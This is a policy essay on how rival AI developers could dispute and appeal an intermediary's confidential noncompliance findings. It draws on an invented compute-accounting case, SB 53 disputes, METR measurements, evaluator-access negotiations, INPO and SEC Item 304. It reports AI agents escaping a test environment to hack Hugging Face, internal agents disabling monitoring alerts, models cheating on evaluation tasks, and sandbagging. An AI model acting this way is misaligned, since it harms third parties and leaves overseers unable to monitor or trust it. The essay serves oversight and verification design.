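# Disputed verdicts and appeals when an intermediary reports an AI developer noncompliant

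## What an adverse finding says and how it can be disputed

Companies that build the most capable AI systems compete closely, and each has reason to fear that being cautious will make it fall behind. One proposed solution is for several developers to agree on safety commitments, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or giving notice before a very large training run, which each keeps as long as the others do. Compliance is hard to check because an inspector would need to see model weights, training data, code and the records of a computing cluster, all of which developers hide from their rivals.

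AI developers could accept a trusted intermediary that inspects each of them confidentially. The inspectors would collect an evidence file (logs, documents, test results and interviews with staff) that the developer's rivals would not see. The intermediary would give the rivals only an attestation, which states whether the developer keeps its commitments. An attestation that it does not is called an adverse finding.

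Rivals who are told only that a developer is "noncompliant" cannot check the finding. The developer may have hidden a training run, a clerk may have misfiled a week of logs, the developer and inspectors may have read a clause differently, or the inspectors may have made a mistake. The developer cannot easily clear itself in public either, because the evidence it needs is usually among the secrets that the arrangement exists to protect. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements between states. An attestation of compliance is no easier to check, because a missed violation, in which the intermediary passes a developer that broke its commitments, looks the same from outside as compliance.

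### An invented case

Suppose four developers sign such an agreement, which requires each to notify the intermediary before any training run of more than 3 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). One of the developers, Larkfield, owns a cluster of 20,000 chips. At the quarterly inspection, the inspectors calculate that 20,000 chips could provide 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. Larkfield's logs account for 38.9 million. The remaining 4.3 million chip-hours are unexplained, and they would be enough for a training run that Larkfield should have declared.

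Larkfield is fictional, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the method, which it calls compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier checks the registry, partly by running some of the declared jobs again. The data centre then tries to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation, which Larkfield fails to do.

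The inspectors show Larkfield a draft of their finding, and Larkfield answers that a cooling fault kept 2,000 chips switched off all quarter. That would explain the gap almost exactly. Larkfield hands over repair tickets, but the inspectors notice that staff wrote most of them after the inspectors announced their visit. The intermediary sends the three rivals only a one-sentence attestation that Larkfield does not comply with the notice clause.

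Larkfield appeals, and a reviewer who was not involved in the finding examines the evidence file. The reviewer asks for a record that nobody had yet used, the electricity readings for the hall that housed the chips said to be idle. During the appeal, an interim restriction bars Larkfield from starting any new large run. If the readings are flat, the finding was wrong and the reviewer withdraws it, but Larkfield has lost some weeks of work and perhaps a customer. If the readings show 2,000 chips drawing full power, the finding stands and the consequences prescribed by the agreement follow, such as expelling Larkfield or releasing the other three from their own promises.

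Almost every step in this story depends on a choice the four developers should have made beforehand, such as whether Larkfield sees the whole file before it answers, who appoints the reviewer, and whether the restriction applies at once or only after the appeal. Developers that leave such points open will have to settle them during the dispute, when each already knows which answer suits it.

Larkfield is invented because there is no real case to follow. As of mid-November 2026, no group of rival AI developers was publicly known to have given an intermediary binding authority over their compliance with commitments to each other. Compulsory outside checks were also still a proposal in the United States. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that legislators were debating a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to have them independently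 audited for security.

The nearest working substitute is a Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks and then follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, says this design trusts companies to choose their own risk practices and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. In the disputes that have arisen over such frameworks, the accusers are outsiders working from published documents, and no intermediary with access to secrets takes part. These disputes are still the best evidence of what a developer and its accusers argue about. The arguments fall into three kinds: what a commitment means, how to measure compliance with it, and what actually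 happened.

### Disputes over meaning

In a dispute over meaning, both sides can accept the same facts and still disagree about what the commitment requires. The clearest example so far followed OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, states that this was the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its own scheme for ranking risks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. It chose the classification as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber evaluations and OpenAI could not rule out that level of capability.

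The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of neglecting one of the duties that came with the classification. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards at this level against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. Because SB 53 makes a developer's own framework legally binding, such a failure would also break the law.

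OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the text. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. Two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article written for the Midas Project, a party to the dispute. The watchdog also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

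That fallback is harder to answer. OpenAI published its clarification together with the model, so the company bound by the rule interpreted it just as the rule began to constrain it. Contract lawyers traditionally read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. That approach would work well enough for a framework that one company drafted alone, but it helps little with an agreement that four rivals drafted together. Such an agreement would have to name someone to interpret it.

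The Midas Project made a second set of accusations in September, this time over missing documentation. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the policy that SB 53 requires. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that under this policy the company will assess each new model in four categories (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; harmful manipulation; loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three in each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards mentions the tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

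OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". The parties agree about what OpenAI published, so the dispute is over whether an assessment under the older framework can fulfill a promise made in the newer one. The accusation looks stronger here than in February because the substitution leaves a gap. By the Midas Project's account, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

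Other developers have made arguments like OpenAI's. Gallagher recounts that xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, and that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, and did not contest the score.

No authority had publicly ruled on either accusation against OpenAI by mid-November 2026. The Midas Project cannot take the matter to court itself. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that the Act gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance, but that the state's attorney general may sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February the attorney general's office would neither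 confirm nor deny an investigation.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards. California opened a formal investigation into the hack. California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions compliance with state law only as something the office monitors across the industry. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, so a court may still have to interpret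 some of them. But nine months after the first accusation, nobody with the power to settle the meaning of "in conjunction with" had publicly done so.

Developers can easily avoid such disputes by promising very little. According to Gallagher, the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53 defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. The same could happen with an agreement among rivals. If it were too vague ever to produce an adverse finding, its members would learn hardly anything from clean attestations.

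### Disputes over measurement

Even if one accepts OpenAI's reading of the Preparedness Framework, the two sides in the February dispute would still disagree about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess this ability. The Midas Project objected that the company's previous, less advanced model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

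Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for autonomous abilities, show how wide the gap can be. METR reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of many different lengths. In June 2026, it published three alternative figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

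The spread comes from how evaluators score runs in which the model cheated, meaning it passed a task without doing it. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, which lowers the estimate, count it as a success, which raises it, or leave it out. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider the June figures robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks cannot measure reliably above 16 hours.

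Now put a limit into an agreement. Suppose the developers promise not to use a model inside the company without extra monitoring once its time horizon passes a certain length, and suppose that one of them has used a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's results and no such monitoring. The verdict depends on the limit and on the scoring rule together:

| Limit in the agreement | Horizon of 11.3 hours | Horizon of 71 hours | Horizon above 270 hours |
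|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | noncompliant | noncompliant | noncompliant |
| 48 hours | compliant | noncompliant | noncompliant |
| 100 hours | compliant | compliant | noncompliant |

With a limit of 10 hours, the scoring rule makes no difference. At 48 or 100 hours, the verdict depends on it, even though nobody has hidden anything or misread a clause. Each side would have a respectable argument. The accused developer can say that a cheated run doesn't show whether the model can do long work, so it should count as a failure. Its rivals can answer that they set the limit because they feared what the model might do unsupervised, and that its getting around the scoring program is a reason to fear that.

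More access to evidence will not settle this, because a reviewer on appeal who read every transcript would still need a rule for counting. Fixing the rule in advance would help. It would name the tasks, the treatment of cheating and the margin of error within which the intermediary makes no adverse finding. But this is only a partial remedy, because models find ways to cheat that the drafters did not foresee, and a suite of tasks that measures one year's models well may be too short for the next year's. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluations is at an early stage, and that verifiers may be unable to assess many important properties of AI systems even once the problems of security and of testing the right model are solved. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging as another open problem. This is deliberate underperformance on a test, by the model or at someone's direction, and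 it can make a measured value too low.

Developers also have a motive to conclude that their systems fall below capability thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since crossing a threshold would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. According to Gallagher, he added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. If an intermediary did the measuring instead, developers would probably put pressure on it by disputing how it scored the results.

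### Disputes over fact

Sometimes the parties agree on the rule and the method but disagree about what happened. Google's update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode on 12 February 2026 may be an example. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had already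 been running on the new model.

The inference is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it. The meaning of "material" is also open to dispute, since one could argue that a jump from 31.1% to 84.6% is a material increase whichever model was underneath. Whether Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the same weights is a factual question, and Google's deployment records should contain the answer. An intermediary with access to them could perhaps find out in an afternoon. The arrangement is best suited to factual disputes like this one, provided the records are reliable.

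Larkfield's missing chip-hours are a harder case, because Larkfield has to prove that something did not happen. Harack and colleagues describe an asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims. One hidden run establishes a violation, but proving innocence requires accounting for everything the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier must confirm that the declared uses of computing power are accurate, that the declared models have the required properties, that nobody is running undeclared work on known clusters, and that no hidden clusters exist. The doubt about Deep Think concerns the accuracy of a declaration, while Larkfield's case concerns undeclared work on a known cluster. If Larkfield had instead rented chips abroad under another name, the inspectors' multiplication would have shown no missing chip-hours, and they would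 have attested to its compliance.

Logs can also be wrong even if no one at the company has altered them. California's complaint notes that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The developer, a broken machine or the model under inspection might therefore have caused a gap in a log, so a developer could deny a violation in good faith and be mistaken.

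The same lawsuit suggests how hard it is for outsiders, even a government, to get the facts. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also alleges that the company refused to give detailed information on all the incidents it knew of, although it had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's view that this is why the full scope of the problem remains unknown. OpenAI disputes this account, and its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort", had published technical and independent reports, and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. No court has tested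 the allegations. If they are even partly right, the agreement has to include a right to inspect before any dispute begins, since an accused developer has a strong incentive to hand over as little as it can.

Independent sources of evidence would help a reviewer most. Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate layers of verification, so that one can catch what another misses: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors for physical signs such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In an appeal, the overlap would also let a reviewer who doubts the log check the power meter, as Larkfield's reviewer did. That use is mostly in the future, however. Baker and colleagues think the layers that depend on hardware will probably remain open to circumvention until there is substantial further research,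 while whistleblowing and interviews could begin with little preparation. For now, a reviewer of a disputed log would have to rely mainly on people who work for the accused developer.

### What the verification literature provides after detection

The main reports on verifying AI agreements focus on detecting violations. Scher and Thiergart state that they cover verification and self-reporting but not enforcement or several other aspects of an agreement. Harack and colleagues go somewhat further, discussing how the intended enforcement shapes the verification an agreement needs, how certain a verifier must be, and what kind of institution should oversee the process. Baker and colleagues include a short appendix on acting on ambiguous findings. They also recommend caution with verification devices that double as enforcement tools, for example by requiring several parties to approve each enforcement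 action. None of the three devotes a section to how an accused party could contest or appeal a finding.

These reports are chiefly about agreements between states, which helps explain the omission. Harack and colleagues describe a Prover, who tries to show that it is keeping the agreement, and a Verifier, who examines all the available information and draws its own conclusion. A government in the Verifier's position may not need a formal verdict, because it can act on its own conclusion. If the other side protests, both have roughly the same evidence to argue over.

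An intermediary examines the evidence in place of the rivals who have to act on its conclusion. Those rivals cannot check the accused developer's reply against the file, and the developer cannot show them the file without revealing its secrets. A rule like that of Baker and colleagues, which requires several parties to approve a sanction, would guard against abuse by one member. It would not make the decision better informed, because all the parties would be relying on the same one-word finding.

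## Who controls the published evidence

A one-word finding is easier to check if the intermediary publishes some of the evidence behind it, but somebody has to decide which evidence. In the autumn of 2026, AI developers and the organisations that test their models spent weeks bargaining over that question for embedded evaluators, who are outside staff working in a developer's offices with access to its internal systems. These evaluators report to the public on risk, while the intermediary in the Larkfield story reports to three rivals on compliance. The secrets involved are much the same, so the bargaining is a fair guide to what a developer would ask for if it expected an accusation.

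### The developers' case for redaction

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies slow down and let embedded evaluators confirm that they had. He said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies limited that independence. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei reserved a right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them.

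Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. Both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one person.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract with language that can bar an evaluator from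 publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Developers already use this language in some cases.

These replies are compatible with much of what the two people described. Anyone with the right to approve a new evaluator's report can veto it, and a right to redact confidential information is nearly a veto if the contract defines "confidential" broadly enough.

Developers have a real reason to keep some evidence confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material, and adds that other details could help malicious actors. But inspectors need compute records to enforce a clause about large training runs. If they published their whole calculation about Larkfield, its rivals would learn the size of the cluster and that Larkfield's declared work filled about 90% of it,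 and could estimate how soon Larkfield might train its next model. If the finding turned out to be wrong, the reviewer could withdraw it, but the rivals would still know the numbers.

According to Reuters, the companies feared that embedded staff might take proprietary information to competitors. Two ideas under discussion were to have the developer's own employees watch the evaluators at work, and to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That ban would be awkward for an agreement among rivals, where one intermediary has to inspect every member. The intermediary could set up a separate team for each developer, but an accused developer could then reasonably ask whether another team would have found it compliant.

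### The evaluators' case for control

Evaluators fear that an accused party with the right to edit an accusation can remove the evidence from it without denying it. Larkfield could ask the inspectors to remove the size of its cluster, then the total of logged hours, then the unexplained remainder. Each request would be defensible, since each number helps a reader work out the others, but the report would then contain only the inspectors' statement that they had found a discrepancy they considered significant.

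A careful editor could remove less, letting the report state that the unexplained amount exceeds the agreement's limit by less than half, but give no other figure. Rivals would then know that the finding rests on a count of chip-hours and not on a contested reading of the clause, and Larkfield would not have to reveal the size of its cluster. Rivals still could not check the count, but they would learn much more than they would from the emptied version, which Larkfield would have strong reason to argue for.

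On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI models, published a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have since signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes a payment depend on what they find.
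2. Developers embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish where they disagree with each other and with the company's employees.
3. Evaluators can speak freely to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and evidence. The developer can redact only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
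4. Developers do not retaliate for unflattering conclusions, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding they can count on even then.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' or other outsiders' data need protection.

The signatories and Amodei are closer than their quarrel suggests, since the signatories accept redaction for intellectual property and Amodei accepts that a developer may not redact a finding because it is unwelcome. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a developer who reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, as the evaluators' own letter allows for such a right. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at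 Newcastle University, made the more useful objection that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". People will disagree about whether the size of a cluster is a "critical" interest, and the letter names nobody to decide. An official or a neutral confidentiality adviser could do so, but the agreement would have to provide for one.

### How METR and Redwood reported on OpenAI

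The fullest public record of evaluators reporting on a developer's failure comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, examined what OpenAI's agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

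OpenAI set the dates that the investigation would cover. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned remedies. The researchers expected to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back for two more days after they raised questions about how it had put the datasets together. After they noted gaps in a second private report, OpenAI invited them back again and supplied a more complete set of transcripts. Without the third visit, they would have published with less evidence. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it spent about $400,000 of credit.

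OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, it could redact anything not already public. The private report quoted more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a task. OpenAI allowed thirty of them to be published, citing intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and put each paraphrase in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some quantities and part of one agent's name.

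Two of the authors' practices would be useful in an adverse finding. They use curly brackets to show which words belong to the agents and which to the researchers. They also declare on the front page that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers cannot inspect the deletions, but they know who vouches for them. If OpenAI had cut something vital and refused to let the authors describe the cut, they would have had to change or drop the declaration.

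The declaration depends on the authors' judgment, however, and a footnote in the same report describes pressure on that judgment. OpenAI's feedback went beyond redactions, and in response the authors made corrections and changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. METR stands by its substantive conclusions and praises OpenAI's openness. Both may well be justified, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been blunter without this pressure.

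A rule against improper redaction would not help here, because the authors made these choices themselves. An intermediary with a binding mandate would face less of this pressure, since a member could not refuse the next inspection without breaking the agreement. The pressure would return whenever the members renewed the intermediary's contract.

Editorial control is therefore of little use to an evaluator who is afraid to exercise it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the Forum's member organisations have close ties to the AI industry through their funders and staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he adds that the Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, cannot deal with the hope of future access influencing current findings. In a report cited by NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*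 (2026), METR itself acknowledges that access to unreleased models and free computing power encourages cordial relations with the companies. These are incentives to be lenient, but neither Bak-Coleman nor METR has shown that they changed a particular conclusion.

Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose when a competitor of the inspected company owns part of the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. This matters more for rivals than for the public, because no developer could accept an adverse finding from an evaluator that a rival controlled, even if everyone knew of the connection.

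### The terms that evaluators accepted

The bargaining produced several settlements. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. First-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is so far in the third tier, which combines similar publication rights with employee-like access.

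OpenAI's terms followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners, including Transluce and Apollo Research, which study how AI models behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its conditions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's.

| Arrangement | What the developer can do to the report | What the evaluator can say about it |
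|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Redact any non-public information | Whether OpenAI removed anything important to the conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Require narrowly defined redactions, without a veto over findings | That it disputes a redaction, without revealing the content |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Request redaction of non-public information; block results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
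| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Request redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

All four arrangements leave the conclusions mainly to the evaluator and give the developer a say over the evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the evaluator's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the pilot. If an intermediary had this right, Larkfield's rivals would receive the verdict with a warning about what was missing. That would be better than the word "noncompliant" alone, but they still could not check the verdict.

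Some of the other terms would do serious damage if rivals copied them into an agreement. For example, Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. An undeclared training run produces such a model, so an intermediary bound by this term could not publish what it learned from testing one. The term makes sense for what Transluce agreed to, a six-week pilot on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

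Evidence from employees raises a similar difficulty. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer can be mistaken about another team's project. But suppose a Larkfield technician tells the inspectors that the 2,000 chips ran all quarter. Under the same rule, the inspectors could publish this only with Larkfield's confirmation or other proof, and a developer that had hidden a training run would be unlikely to confirm it.

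The technician might never get that far. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them. OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. This would do little to reassure a whistleblower. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing among the few kinds of verification that could start soon, so an agreement among rivals should not adopt a rule that makes informants go through the developer they are accusing.

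When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about a redaction, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted findings. Transluce describes it as an independent oversight committee, and it may be a fair judge of a dispute about safety tests. But Larkfield's rivals would be unlikely to let a committee of Larkfield's board decide what they can read about the company.

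### The publication rules in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed more general rules in January, before any of these negotiations. Miles Brundage heads AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, and he later signed the evaluators' letter. Under the proposal, a company gets structured opportunities to correct factual errors, while the auditor guards against undue influence on the conclusions. The auditor then writes a standardized report that covers the audit's scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board and executives receive the full text, as do regulators in some cases. Outsiders can receive a summary or a redacted version.

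Separating corrections from redactions is especially useful for adverse findings. A developer that asks for a correction claims that a statement is false and can be required to produce evidence, whereas one that asks for a redaction claims only that the statement is sensitive, which may be true of an accurate accusation. Larkfield's account of the cooling fault should be treated as a correction. If an intermediary handled both kinds of request in one round of "comments", it could delete a passage that Larkfield disliked but had never shown to be wrong.

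Brundage and colleagues also propose that each report state its level of assurance on a four-level scale. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides, and at the highest it can rule out significant deception. Larkfield's rivals could then judge how far the finding depends on Larkfield's own records without seeing them. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even the best report would need a caveat.

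This plan serves rivals poorly. They have more at stake than the general public, since the finding may lead them to abandon their own promises. Yet the accused would be least willing to show them the full text, so they would have to rely on the public version. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could punish an intermediary for careless work, which might reassure rivals about findings in general, but it would not decide whether Larkfield broke the agreement.

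### Private ratings and pressure from the board: INPO

The American nuclear industry has long relied on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which keeps almost all of its evidence from the public. Utilities founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees describes how it works in his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

INPO sends a team to each plant at regular intervals that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers, who reply with what they will fix. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the rating to the utility's chief executive. It shares the ratings with the other chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where INPO's president goes through the results plant by plant, but the public does not see them. If a plant fails to improve,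 INPO writes to the chief executive and can then go to the board of directors. It can also suspend a utility's membership.

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of this. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, bypassed the plant's managers and wrote to the company that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and that the company's corporate leadership was at fault. Within weeks the company's president resigned and its chairman announced his early retirement.

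The regulator had closed the plant, and it had been shut for nine months when INPO forced a change of leadership without publishing a rating. The case can be read as a success for private escalation, but Rees argues that INPO's influence depends partly on the regulator's backing. An AI intermediary in a purely private agreement would have no similar backing.

INPO's members also had less reason than AI developers to keep secrets from each other. In the 1980s most American utilities sold electricity as regional monopolies, so a utility could let a neighbouring utility's engineers walk through its plant without losing customers to that utility. They also had a strong interest in each other's safety, since another serious accident at any plant could have closed the others. AI developers have shared some of that interest since the Hugging Face attack, but they compete for the same customers,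 and Larkfield would not let a rival's engineers read its logs.

The letter to the board is the useful part for an adverse finding, because it lets an intermediary show the complete evidence to people who have power over the accused developer and are already entitled to see its secrets. If a Larkfield manager had hidden the run from the directors, a private letter could expose it within days without revealing the size of the cluster to rivals. If the directors had approved the run, the letter would only warn them that the inspectors were close. An agreement could therefore require the intermediary to inform the board at once and the agreement's other members after a short fixed period, whatever the board replied. Without the fixed period, rivals might keep honoring commitments that Larkfield had already broken.

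### Two public accounts of a dispute: Item 304

American securities law handles disputes between a company and its inspector differently. Public companies must have an outside auditor check their accounts. The auditor sees confidential records that investors cannot, and if the auditor finds something wrong, the company can respond by hiring a different one. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, a disclosure rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), makes it harder to do this quietly.

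When an auditor leaves, the company must file a public notice within four business days stating whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed. The company must also describe any disagreement from the last two financial years and the months since that was serious enough for the auditor to have mentioned in its report if left unresolved, even if the two sides later settled it. It must also report certain warnings, such as the auditor saying it could no longer rely on management's statements.

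The company gives the auditor a copy of this account no later than the day of filing and asks it to write to the SEC, stating whether it agrees with the account and, if not, where it disagrees. The company must file the letter publicly, normally within ten business days. It must also disclose whether it has authorised the old auditor to fully answer its successor's questions about any disagreement.

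Super Micro Computer, a server maker, disclosed in an October 2024 filing that its auditor, Ernst & Young, had resigned because it was no longer willing to rely on what management and the audit committee told it. The company said it disagreed with the decision. Its shares lost about a third of their value that day, as investors acted on the auditor's word without seeing any of the underlying papers. In December, a special committee that the company's own board had set up contradicted the auditor, reporting no evidence of misconduct by management.

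Item 304 would need changes to work for AI developers. It applies only when the auditor leaves, so a company that keeps its auditor can keep many disagreements private. An agreement among developers would have to require an exchange of statements after every adverse finding, and probably after any redaction that the intermediary opposed. The SEC can bring an enforcement action over a false filing, but a private agreement would need its own penalty to deter Larkfield from giving a false account.

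With those changes, Larkfield might tell the other three developers that the inspectors found too many unexplained chip-hours, and that it contests the finding because a cooling fault had switched off part of its cluster. The intermediary might reply that it agrees with this description of the finding, but that staff wrote most of the repair tickets after they knew an inspection was coming. Neither side would have to give the size of the cluster. The intermediary would have to include Larkfield's defence, and Larkfield could not edit the reply.

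The three rivals would learn much more than one word. They could see that the dispute is about whether the chips were switched off, and that the hall's electricity readings would probably settle it. Item 304 doesn't assign anyone to read them, so the developers would still have to agree on who does.

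## Private arbitration behind closed doors

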